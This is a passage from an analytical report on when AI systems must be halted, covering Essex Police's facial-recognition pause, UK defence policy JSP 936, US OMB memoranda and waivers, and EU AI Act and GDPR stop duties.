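Lowering the threshold would reduce one kind of unfairness but worsen another. In the laboratory's results, going from 55 to 45 narrows the gap between Black and white men from 8 points to 5, but raises the false positive rate for Black people more than sixfold. But with a watchlist of the size Essex uses, false positives would be roughly a hundred times rarer than in the table. For a list of 1,800, the laboratory considers the software equitable at 50 and 45 as well.

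### When and why the pause began

The sources give three explanations. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* attributes the pause to an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. This is wrong, because the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) states that the force had already paused before the audit, which took place in November.

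Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) attributes the pause to the Cambridge report. Jennings also lists that report as a reason, but he dates the pause to 26 August 2025 and links it to three false positives in the preceding nine days:

- On 18 August, the software accepted a watchlist photograph of only 1.9 kilobytes, which it should have rejected.
- On 23 August, a 9-kilobyte photograph produced a score of 55.19, barely above the threshold.
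- On 26 August, a side-on photograph of a missing child produced a score of 75.46 for someone else. At 216 kilobytes, this file was well above the recommended size.

The first of these came from a tiny image, as the false alert in Southend had, even though Corsight had since reconfigured the software to prevent another. The third would have passed every threshold in the laboratory's results.

The false alerts were therefore probably the immediate trigger. The force must have had the Cambridge report by about then, because the laboratory's report came three months after it and the force discussed both studies on 20 November. The ethnic gap was at least a reason for prolonging the pause. In its public statements in March and May 2026, the force mentioned only the possible bias. That explanation was true, but it left out three mistaken matches in nine days and made the pause look like the result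 of careful research.

### The regulator and the ethics committee

The entry for the ICO's *Essex Police* (2026) audit, dated 17 March 2026, notes that the force consented to it. Biometric Update reports that the regulator rated the force's live facial recognition "reasonable" for data protection. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* says the force had to "reduce the risks" before resuming. That wording doesn't specify how small the gap between ethnic groups had to be or who had to measure it.

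The regulator has since reported on five police forces. It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* quotes a senior official saying "significant improvements are still needed".

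The local Data Ethics Committee (2025), an independent advisory body, discussed the conflicting studies with the force on 20 November. Its members advised the force not to ignore either study and suggested bringing the two research teams together to explain why their results differed. They also wanted regular testing suited to the people of Essex. The force later said it had adopted the committee's recommendations, but neither its revised assessment nor its public explanation records a meeting between the teams.

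The force instead asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, to interpret the results. He advised against going below 50 unless circumstances were exceptional. He also advised against going above 55, because that would miss too many dangerous offenders. He said the force could go down to 51, but that the 1.7% gain in identifications was not necessarily worth 0.23% more false alarms.

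The second number appears to come from the test with 180,000 photographs. With a watchlist of about 2,000, lowering the threshold would add roughly 25 false alerts per million faces and find about 17 more of every 1,000 wanted people who passed. This makes a lower threshold, which the Cambridge researchers had recommended, look considerably more attractive, but the force kept the threshold at 55.

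### What changed before the restart

The revised assessment is dated 19 February 2026, but it refers to the publication of both studies in March. It describes several changes.

| Problem | Change | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|
| Poor watchlist photographs | The software rejects faces less than 100 pixels wide | No outside check listed |
| Poor live images | The software waits until a face reaches 60 pixels, up from 50 | No outside check listed |
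| Black people identified more often | Corsight altered the algorithm | Corsight |
| Bias in later deployments | Quarterly reviews of alerts and outcomes by age, gender and ethnicity | The force |

The image-size filters probably help with blurred photographs, but they do not address the side-on picture of the missing child. The larger weakness is that the assessment lists no new test of the altered algorithm to confirm Corsight's statement to the force that it had reduced the ethnic gap and was working on further improvements.

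Jennings writes that a threshold has to suit the particular software. If Corsight changed its algorithm substantially after the two studies, their results may no longer apply, including the finding that a threshold of 55 is equitable. If the changes were small, the gap probably remains. In May 2025, critics objected to evidence about other companies' algorithms and to Corsight's claims about its own. Less than a year later, the force was relying on tests of an earlier version of Corsight's algorithm and on the company's claims about the new one.

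The force also examined its past deployments and found no disparity in what happened after alerts, including arrests. That review can detect differences in how officers treat people the software has flagged, but not the problem the Cambridge researchers found, because there is no record of the wanted people the software misses.

A retest would have been fairly easy. The force's policy allows for a "blue watchlist" of police officers or staff who walk past the cameras to test the system. Outside researchers could have repeated the Chelmsford test with the altered software, and the force could have set the largest acceptable gap before seeing the results.

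It is unclear whether anyone independent had the power to insist on this. Jennings wrote and owns the assessment, and he is also the Authorising Officer, who approves deployments and sets the threshold. Peter Fussey, an academic at Southampton, was due to review the system's ethics and compliance with human rights, but the revised assessment still gives the date of his equitability assessment as "to be agreed".

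### The force's case for resuming

Essex Police also has a good case. It paused without an order from the regulator, commissioned two outside studies and published both. The laboratory's estimate of false positives was far below the national limit, and officers check every alert before they approach anyone. The force also argues that the software does the same job as an officer standing on a busy street with photographs of 1,000 people, but faster and more reliably.

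Its strongest argument is that stopping leads to fewer arrests. By the time of the pause, 76 deployments had led to 120 arrests, including for robbery and serious sexual offences. That is about ten a month, so a seven-month pause may have prevented around 70 arrests, though officers would have found some of those people in other ways. A gap in how often the software finds wanted people is a poor reason to stop looking for any of them indefinitely. But the force could have restarted deployments and retested the software at the same time, since actors can walk past working cameras, as they had in Chelmsford.

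### Results since April 2026

According to Corsight figures reported by Biometric Update, the force carried out 22 deployments after the restart and scanned 353,000 faces. The scans led to 173 alerts, 143 interventions and 57 arrests, with no false matches.

The absence of false matches is weak evidence of improvement. At the force's earlier rate of four in 2.6 million, 353,000 faces would produce about half a false match on average, so zero was the most likely result even without any improvement. The arrest rate rose from one for every 21,600 faces before the pause to one for every 6,200 afterwards. The software may have improved, or officers may have chosen better locations and photographs. Either could be true whether or not the ethnic gap narrowed.

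In June 2026, Essex Police's web page listed one "incorrect intervention" but no incorrect alerts among 16 recent deployments. This could mean that officers approached the wrong person after a correct alert. The same page attributes all four earlier false positives to poor-quality images, whereas Jennings describes one of the images as reasonable and another as much larger than recommended. The page also equates a false positive rate of 0.2% with 1 in 57,000, but 0.2% is 1 in 500.

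Kent Police, the neighbouring force, plans to adopt the Essex system and has also relied on borrowed evidence. *Equality impact assessment* (Watkin, 2026), dated 19 June, again uses the threshold of 0.6 from tests of the NEC algorithm and calls the Southend error the "first and only" false positive. Watkin mentions an interim Cambridge report that supported the threshold, but he does not mention the ethnic gap, which had been public for three months. The consultation record lists the date for Kent's ethics committee as still to be confirmed, yet the same entry states that the committee considered the technology to be in the public interest in Kent.

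### Scanning everyone to find a few

Big Brother Watch (2026) objects to both bias and the general surveillance of people whom the police have no reason to suspect. Before the pause, Essex Police scanned about 21,600 faces for each arrest. Nearly all of them belonged to people who were not wanted, and better software would not change that. The group adds that the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime. This weakens any claim that the cameras deter offenders, though arresting someone wanted for a serious offence is worthwhile even if the crime rate stays the same.

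This objection does not seem to have influenced the pause or the restart. The force's actions during the pause all concerned accuracy, bias or advice on the test results. The Data Ethics Committee discussed image quality, training and how to explain the system to the public. At an earlier ethics meeting, a panel member had asked how the force would avoid a "chilling presence" at protests and community events. The officer there called this a good point and made a note of it, but the revised assessment does not mention protests.

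The force considers privacy for each deployment. Its April 2026 policy acknowledges the debate about wide-scale monitoring and requires the Authorising Officer to consider the rights of everyone the cameras are likely to film. That assessment could stop a deployment in a particular town, but it leaves the programme in place.

National politicians were better placed to decide whether police should scan crowds at all. In December 2025 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, opened a ten-week public consultation on the law governing facial recognition. Nearly three weeks before the consultation closed, the ministry announced that the number of camera vans would rise from 10 to 50.

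## Rules that order a halt in UK defence and US federal agencies

Essex Police decided for itself when to pause and restart its cameras, but the UK Ministry of Defence and the US federal government have written compulsory halts into their rules on AI. The British rule depends mainly on how much harm a system is doing or might do, while the American one depends mainly on whether an agency has completed a list of safeguards.

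### From "should" to "must"

In 2023 NIST, the US standards institute, published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. One passage, reproduced in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), covers when to halt an AI system. Paragraph 91 of the UK Ministry of Defence's policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) repeats the passage almost word for word, although the policy's reference list does not include NIST. The policy, known as JSP 936, binds military and civilian staff throughout the ministry.

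| | NIST framework | JSP 936, paragraph 91 |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" | Deployment or development "must be halted in a safe manner" |
| Trigger | Unacceptable risk, "such as" imminent significant impacts, severe harm already happening, or catastrophic risk | Unacceptable ethical risk, "i.e." the same three conditions |
| End of the halt | When the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently | The same |

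In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice, so the change of verb strengthens the rule. The change from "such as" to "i.e." weakens it, because three examples of unacceptable risk now read like a complete definition. If a personnel program ranked women slightly too low for promotion year after year, the harm would be neither sudden nor catastrophic, and a manager could deny that it was severe. An organisation following NIST could still call the risk unacceptable, but one following the first sentence of paragraph 91 would find that harder.

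The second sentence of paragraph 91 is broader and requires staff to take a system out of use if it behaves "outside the acceptable bounds (including on ethical grounds)", until someone reviews it at the appropriate level. The effect of this rule depends on who sets the bounds. NIST leaves that to each organisation, because the level of acceptable risk varies with the use and changes over time. Under JSP 936, teams must define performance targets for their AI and monitor whether it meets them. They must also analyse it for unwanted bias, but they don't have to set a maximum gap between groups. A drone that recognises too few vehicles to meet its target would clearly be out of bounds, but the promotion program would be out of bounds only if somebody had already set a limit on the gap between groups.

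Paragraph 91 also doesn't specify who orders the halt. That is a serious omission in a rule for emergencies, because a junior operator who notices the problem may not know whether she has the authority to act.

### Whose harm counts

Under JSP 936, teams must identify everyone a system affects, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assess the effects on each group. The policy suggests headings from the ministry's work on *human security*, which means the safety and welfare of people rather than of states. It refers to seven headings but lists eight. The examples below are invented and concern software that plans supply routes during an operation abroad.

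| Heading | Possible harm to local people |
|---|---|
| Physical | Convoys drive fast through villages |
| Political | Stored route data shows who attended a protest |
| Economic | Traffic closes the road to a market |
| Cultural | Heavy lorries damage a shrine |
| Health | Convoys hold up ambulances |
| Food | Farmers cannot move their harvest |
| Environmental | Vehicles pollute a river crossing |
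| Informational | The army misleads residents about closures |

A team of logistics officers would probably think of the first of these without help, but might not think of the food or the shrine. The headings are therefore useful even without a scale for measuring harm.

The policy separates harmful effects from a weapon's intended military effects. Killing an enemy soldier in a lawful attack is an intended effect, while killing a farmer with the same missile is a harm. Even when the weapon has its intended effect, teams should still show that the benefit of using AI outweighs the wider damage.

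The rules on consulting the people a system affects are less realistic. Teams must involve "users" in developing and testing a system, and a footnote defines users to include anyone the system affects. Taken literally, this would require the ministry to invite the villagers to test its route planner, which would be impractical before a secret operation.

### How a project reaches a minister

Every project needs an ethical risk assessment at the start and another whenever a material change alters the risk. *How often are ethical risk assessments required?*, a training card for developers, gives examples such as a move from office use to operations and an update that lets a system keep learning.

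According to *How can the MOD AI Principles help me assess and manage ethical risk?*, the team starts the assessment by describing what it wants to achieve, why it needs AI, whom the system might affect, where people will use it and how it might fail. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024), from a September meeting, describe a second stage for projects with medium or higher risks, in which specialists help the team understand and reduce those risks. A log records the risks, the mitigations and the benefits the team hopes to gain.

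The project's overall rating then determines who has to approve it.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

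A project can reach ministers this way even if it is too cheap to reach them on cost alone. This partly solves the problem with financial registers described earlier, because possible harm to people outside the ministry can by itself raise the level of approval required. Officials want senior leaders to review these risks so that they can assure ministers, and through them Parliament, that the ministry uses AI safely.

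AI merits "special attention" if it is involved in the use of physical force, or if it is novel or contentious. Teams must refer such projects to the ministry's AI policy unit "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". It is unclear whether that condition applies to every weapon. If it does, a team can avoid the referral by rating its weapon's ethical risk as moderate.

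### Approval based on residual risk

Approval depends on the residual risk rating, which assumes that the mitigations are "working as intended". For example, software might mark 1,000 vehicles in drone video as hostile in a month, 100 of them wrongly. Two analysts check each one before anyone acts, and the team expects them to catch 95 of the 100 errors. The team rates the risk as moderate based on the five errors it expects to remain, so the Army can approve the project itself.

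During a battle, the analysts have a few seconds for each vehicle and tend to agree with the software. If they catch only half the errors, 50 remain, which is ten times as many as the Army approved. A team that had started from 50 errors might have had to send the project to ministers.

The policy gives no specific reason for using residual risk. One good reason would be that nearly every weapon is extremely dangerous without safeguards, so a ladder based on untreated risk would put most of them at the top, and ministers would learn little from it about which ones had poor controls. The September minutes describe a related aim, a process proportionate and practical for project teams.

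But assuming that mitigations work lowers the risk rating most for the projects that depend on them most. Canada's deduction for mitigation has a similar weakness. It would be safer to give the approver the ratings with and without mitigations, and test results from people working under realistic pressure. If the analysts had never practised with four seconds per vehicle, the approver could then ask for that test or refuse the lower rating.

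JSP 936 does require monitoring after launch, which could reveal that the analysts were missing errors, but whether it does so in time depends on the system. Mistakes made by a personnel program may come to light within months, whereas an army may never find out whom it killed by mistake.

### Trade-offs with military need

Under paragraph 93, ethical risks may "require trade-offs with operational effectiveness and military requirements". Each defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee its use of AI, and this officer must make sure that the risks of the trade-off are identified and managed.

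The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024) record the officials' reasons, given at a meeting in May. They thought ethical decisions were rarely a matter of yes or no, and that a checklist could not settle them. With Ukraine in mind, they also wanted to buy AI quickly in a war without undermining "the tempo of operations". Someone at the meeting replied that it would be "questionable" to give up robustness and reliability for speed. The training card on ethical risk warns that "doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage", although it accepts that urgent purchases may need a different approach.

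If a system that shoots down incoming missiles starts to misidentify aircraft, leaving it on could kill airline passengers, but switching it off could kill everyone on the base. The policy allows for this trade-off. Under it, a halt must be safe, and designers should consider whether a system should shut down or keep working when it fails. A commander might restrict the missile system to the direction of the attack instead of turning it off.

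Nothing in JSP 936 lets a commander waive the halt, but paragraph 91 applies only to "unacceptable" risk, and military need can change what people are willing to accept. An error rate that would end a peacetime exercise might seem tolerable in the second week of a war, and paragraph 91 would then no longer require a halt. A commander would find it harder to accept such an error rate if the team had written down separate peacetime and wartime limits before deployment. The law of armed conflict still applies in either case.

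Officials have also allowed flexibility in the policy as a whole. A cover note calls JSP 936 "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry didn't want to handicap research while it built the tools. That is a fair reason to let a laboratory project comply later, but a poor one for a system already in use.

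In the cover note, the ministry also explains why it has no list of banned systems. In its view, compliance depends on how a system works rather than on what it does. Officials think a safe version of almost any idea is probably possible, though they accept that some ideas may be impossible to make safe. This approach still encourages teams to fix a system rather than ask, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did, whether to build one at all.

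### What the ministry has reported

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) summarises statements from its Responsible AI Senior Officers. It describes the ministry's work on responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Seventeen organisations had appointed such an officer, and more than half had introduced ethics guidance and training. The biggest problem in all the statements was a shortage of qualified people.

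The officers' job is to set up processes, not to test or certify systems. Organisations manage risks "at the lowest appropriate level", which the ministry says balances speed and safeguards. This is practical because the people closest to a system usually notice its faults first, but it also means that the team with the most to lose from a delay often decides whether to tell anyone more senior.

The report concludes that each organisation manages its ethical risks appropriately for the risks it holds. It does not give the number of assessments, the number of projects at each rating or any example of a halt. The lack of examples is weak evidence that no project has been halted, because the report's purpose was to describe how far the organisations had developed their processes. But without the figures, readers cannot check whether those processes are appropriate. If 200 projects had been assessed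 and none had scored above moderate, for example, Parliament might reasonably ask how teams were calculating residual risk.

Outsiders also cannot examine the method in detail. The risk assessment toolkit is in the second part of the policy, which *JSP 936*, an entry in the training cards' supporting resources, lists as unavailable to the general public. In *AI and Defence*, Whittaker describes a newer public handbook from the Defence AI Centre with templates and routes for escalating problems, but its material on law, ethics and governance was still in development when he wrote.

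A June 2026 review by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow identified eight areas where JSP 936 is hard to apply, including managing evidence (summarised in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*). They considered the policy a sound foundation that needs better methods, guidance and skills behind it. They studied the policy's requirements, so their findings show where teams are likely to struggle rather than how often they have.

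The ministry promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years. It had issued the policy internally by May 2024, so a review was due in 2026. NIST is also revising its framework, so the passage on stopping may change.

### Two American memoranda

The US rule comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Under President Biden, OMB set requirements for AI that affects people's rights or safety. It published them in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum known as M-24-10. Agencies had to adopt the required practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*.

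Agencies could also ask for an extension or a waiver. OMB granted extensions of up to a year, but under Young's memorandum each agency's own Chief AI Officer granted waivers. Mintz's *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) wrongly describes the waivers as coming from OMB too. MeriTalk, a news outlet covering government technology, reports that waivers needed a detailed justification based on the particular system.

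In April 2025, President Trump's OMB director replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It kept a duty to stop but gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document their compliance. In effect, an agency that had missed the first deadline got another 16 months.

M-25-21 has a single category, *high-impact AI*. It covers AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, health, safety or access to services such as housing and credit, or that significantly affect infrastructure or valuable government property. Fifteen kinds of use are presumed to qualify if the AI's output is a principal basis for what the agency does. They include searching for faces in public places, detecting benefit fraud and assessing the risk posed by foreign visitors, so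 American versions of the systems in Essex, Amsterdam and Canada could all qualify.

A system is not exempt just because a human makes the final decision. But an agency could argue that its software is only one of several things an officer considers, and therefore not a "principal basis" for the decision, even if officers nearly always follow it.

The US memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems, and it exempts intelligence agencies from the required practices. The UK's JSP 936 applies to weapons and intelligence tools as well as office software, so it covers many of the most dangerous systems that the memorandum leaves to other policies.

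### What agencies have to do

Agencies must follow seven practices for high-impact AI:

- test the system before deployment
- complete an impact assessment
- monitor performance and harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer people a human review and an appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

The impact assessment compares the expected benefit with the agency's existing process and considers the effects of both using and not using AI. A reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system looks for gaps. The official who accepts the risk then signs the assessment.

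Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, finds that the 2025 rules dropped several protections from 2024. The earlier rules required agencies to look actively for discrimination, notify people affected by AI decisions and keep options for opting out. Under the 2025 rules, agencies document possible effects on civil rights and offer remedies afterwards. These remedies suit people who know that software helped refuse their claim, since those who never learn of it are unlikely to appeal.

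If a high-impact use does not comply with the practices, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Agencies must also have a plan to discontinue a system that performs badly, and must stop using any system whose risks they cannot properly mitigate. The first duty is easier to enforce than paragraph 91 of JSP 936, because an inspector can check whether a signed assessment exists much more easily than whether a harm is "severe".

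Good paperwork does not guarantee good results, as Amsterdam found in its pilot. A US agency with a similar model and the same safeguards could comply with most of M-25-21 before launch. Only the other two duties, which cover poor performance and unmanageable risk, would then require it to stop the model, and the memorandum sets no threshold for either.

### Ways to avoid a halt

If an agency had not completed the seven practices for an existing system by April 2026, it could keep the system running in two ways, and new projects have a third option.

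| Route | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassify the system | Written reasons why a presumed high-impact use does not meet the definition | An agency official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer |
| Waive a practice | The practice would increase overall risk, or be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations" | The Chief AI Officer |
| Run a pilot | A proposed use, limited in scale and duration, with a choice to take part "when possible" | The Chief AI Officer |

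A waiver can be the right decision. Langevin describes REACH VET, a Department of Veterans Affairs program that uses health records to predict which veterans are at high risk of suicide, so that clinicians can contact them. Suppose the department had every practice in place except an appeals process. Switching off the model could lead to deaths, while a delay in setting up appeals would probably do much less harm. The first ground for a waiver fits this case well.

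The second ground is more worrying because it concerns the agency's operations rather than the people affected. Langevin also describes a plan to test AI in deciding whether Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, should approve certain treatments. An agency in that position might argue that thorough testing would delay its work against fraud. A waiver would keep the agency on schedule, but if the software was wrong, patients would wait for treatment they needed.

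The Chief AI Officer must base each waiver on a written risk assessment, renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days. The officer cannot delegate the decision, and the agency must publish a summary where the law allows. But the officer can renew a waiver any number of times and waive several practices for one system, so an agency could keep a poorly tested system running for years. OMB could close this gap by requiring its own approval for a second renewal.

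The pilot exemption would have covered much of what happened in Amsterdam. Agencies use pilots to learn whether a system works, so some flexibility is sensible, and under M-25-21 they should follow the practices where practicable. But people in a pilot can suffer the same harm as people in a full deployment, and the memorandum sets no numerical limit for "limited scale".

Officials justify this flexibility mainly by the need to adopt AI faster. Vought wanted agencies to have only the requirements necessary for responsible use, and to let lower-level officials accept risks so that "swift action is possible". Greg Barbaccia, OMB's chief information officer, says in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* that the policies address "a widening gap in adopting AI". Government delays also harm people, such as a disabled applicant who waits months for a decision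 that software could speed up.

The Chief AI Officers who grant the waivers have conflicting jobs, however. Young's memorandum asked them to promote AI as well as control its risks, so the conflict predates the Trump administration. A White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk later made the conflict worse by giving priority to promotion, describing the officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy".

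### Early evidence on compliance

Most agencies published their compliance plans in September and October 2025. Langevin compared four of them in an article published about three weeks before the April 2026 deadline. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, which manages much of the government's shared technology, did not disclose in their plans whether they had any waivers. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, expected none, and the small agency was still writing its procedure for granting them.

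An agency that expects no waivers may be planning to comply fully or to classify few of its systems as high-impact. The plans are also forecasts, so they cannot show how many systems agencies later fixed, waived or switched off. Langevin thinks agencies with more staff and expertise will apply the rules more thoroughly, and cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under earlier federal rules on AI. That record is a reason to doubt that every agency met the deadline, though it does not show which ones missed it.

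Counting the waivers and reclassifications in the published summaries should give part of the answer. An agency with none of either must say so publicly. The memorandum does not require agencies to announce that they have switched off a system, although OMB could ask for this in its instructions for their yearly lists of AI uses. Those announcements would be the most direct evidence that the duty to discontinue works.

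### Who can overrule the organisation

In both countries, the organisation that wants to use a system usually judges whether the system has to stop. In the US, the reviewer must be independent of the developers but still works for the agency, and the official responsible for accepting the risk can do so despite the reviewer's objections. Britain recommends but does not require independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects. The Ministry of Defence's ethics panel includes outside critics, but it only advises, and the Second Permanent Under Secretary chaired it in September 2024. The holder of that post also approves severe and critical risks.

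Internal review has some advantages. A defence official can see secret evidence, and a doctor at a veterans' hospital knows what her patients would lose if a system were shut down. An internal reviewer could keep these advantages and still have real power if an objection sent the case to someone outside the project's chain of command.

The public has much less influence. If an American agency refuses someone a benefit, they may be able to appeal, but M-25-21 "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so they cannot use it to make the agency switch off the software. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, could do more on their behalf. In her memorandum, Young asked agencies to consider putting inspectors general on their AI governance boards, but they do not appear in Vought's list of board members.

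## European law on risks to rights, and the Grok image tool

The British and American rules mostly leave the decision to halt a system to the organisation that wants it, whereas European Union (EU) law also lets outside regulators order a halt. Three EU laws require some organisations to assess risks to people's *fundamental rights*, such as privacy, dignity and equal treatment. The AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems much like products, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms. Only the GDPR requires an organisation that finds a high remaining risk to consult a regulator before it starts processing the data.

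### Uses that no assessment can justify

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses outright, whatever their benefits. The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and cover:

- manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in such ways
- scoring people on their behaviour or character, if this leads to unjustified bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone
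- building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion or sexuality
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people

A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For some of the bans, a company has to judge whether a harm is "significant" or a scoring system's effects are "unjustified". Lawmakers added two more bans after the Grok scandal, and these took effect on 2 December 2026.

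### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act allows, under certain conditions, *high-risk* uses such as deciding welfare claims, hiring staff and scoring credit. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system, from the *deployer*, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 27* page sets out the main duty to assess effects on rights, which applies to some deployers before they first use a high-risk system.

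Public bodies have to do the assessment, as do private companies that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* page gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 6* adds companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance, and notes an exemption for systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supplies. The requirement does not cover an ordinary private employer that uses AI to reject job applicants.

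The table applies the six required parts to a city that buys software to check welfare applications. The answers are invented.

| Required part | What the city might write |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | It selects applications for investigation |
| For how long and how often | On every new application, for two years |
| Who is likely to be affected | Applicants, their partners and their children |
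| Specific risks of harm | Needless home visits, late payments, more errors for single parents |
| Human oversight | A caseworker reviews every flag |
| What happens if the harm occurs | A named manager corrects errors, and applicants can complain to her |

The city sends the completed form to the *market surveillance authority*, the national regulator for AI systems, but does not have to wait for an answer. The city must update the form if any part goes out of date.

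Article 27 does not require the city to rate the risks, consult applicants or compare the software with other ways of doing the job. It also sets no level of risk at which the city must drop the plan. A city could predict 5,000 needless investigations and still meet the duty. The form is still useful to a regulator, because a city that wrote down a danger cannot later claim that nobody foresaw it. The last row would be a good place for a stop condition, though the city is free to leave one out.

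### Duties to suspend, withdraw or recall

The duties to stop a system are in other parts of the Act.

| Rule | Who must act | Trigger | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26 | Deployer | Reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or rights | Suspend use and tell the provider and regulator |
| Article 20 | Provider | Reason to think that the system breaks the Act | Immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it |
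| Article 79 | National regulator | A risky system breaks the Act | Order correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most |
| Article 82 | National regulator | A high-risk system complies but still presents a risk | Order measures that remove the risk |

The deployer's duty in the European Commission's *Article 26* is stronger than the British defence rule in one respect, because the city needs only a reason to think there may be a risk, while the British rule requires a severe, imminent or catastrophic harm. But the Act takes its definition of risk from EU product law, which treats as risks only dangers beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the product's purpose, so a city that considers 1,000 needless investigations acceptable would see no reason to suspend the system.

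The European Commission's *Article 20* makes the provider's duty depend on a breach of the Act rather than on harm. If a provider or deployer does not act, the European Commission's *Article 79* obliges the regulator to restrict or ban the system provisionally. Other countries' regulators then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system falls under an Article 5 ban.

Article 82 covers the situation in Amsterdam, where a model passed its assessments and then performed badly on real people. It lets a regulator require action even when all the paperwork is in order. The American list of practices has no such provision.

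### The dates now in force

Most of these duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the AI Act to postpone the high-risk rules, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement by the Commission and national regulators, including Article 79 |
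| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes intimate pictures without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including Articles 20, 26 and 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The postponement for stand-alone systems is 16 months, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. It can be much longer for older systems. A city that started using its welfare software in November 2027 and did not significantly change the design would have until August 2030 to comply, while a private bank with an equally old credit-scoring system might never have to.

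Regulators can already use Article 79, but only for a breach of a rule that is in force. For now, those rules are mainly the bans and the duties to label AI-generated content.

The amendments also let a deployer reuse parts of its data protection assessment in the rights assessment. This avoids some duplicate work, but officials who copy the privacy sections could easily overlook people who lose a benefit even though their data was not misused.

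### The GDPR's rule on residual risk

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment if its planned use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. If the risk would still be high with the planned safeguards, the organisation must consult the data protection regulator before processing starts, under Article 36. The regulator normally has up to eight weeks to give written advice, with up to six more in complex cases, and it can also forbid the processing.

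This is a real stop condition, but the organisation itself decides whether the condition is met. As with the British defence ministry's approval ladder, an organisation that trusts an untested safeguard can rate the risk low enough to avoid outside scrutiny.

### How HUDERIA rates a right

Neither Article 27 nor the GDPR explains how to rate damage to a right. HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, offers one way to do this. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024. Assessors study the context, consult the people the system may affect, rate the risks and plan mitigations. For each right, they consider probability and the three parts of severity in the UN principles (scale, scope and reversibility).

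Suppose a social network with pictures of 100 million people plans to add a button that lets any user edit any picture with AI. A rating for the right to private life might look like this.

| Factor | Illustrative rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | High | A fake sexual picture can humiliate someone and damage her work and relationships |
| Scope | High | If users target one person in 1,000, that is 100,000 people |
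| Reversibility | Low | The network can delete its own copy but not the copies that people saved |
| Probability | High | Apps that "undress" people have already shown the demand |
| Overall | Very high | Do not launch until tests show that the tool refuses sexual edits of real people |

The method prescribes no formula for the last row, which avoids the arithmetic problems of risk matrices but leaves more room for a team to reach the answer it wants. Rating each right separately helps, because the button also gives users a new way to express themselves, and a single average score could let that benefit hide the damage to the people in the pictures.

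The Council of Europe's convention on AI requires governments to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. HUDERIA, which accompanies the convention, does not itself oblige anyone to halt an AI system.

### Can anyone weigh a right?

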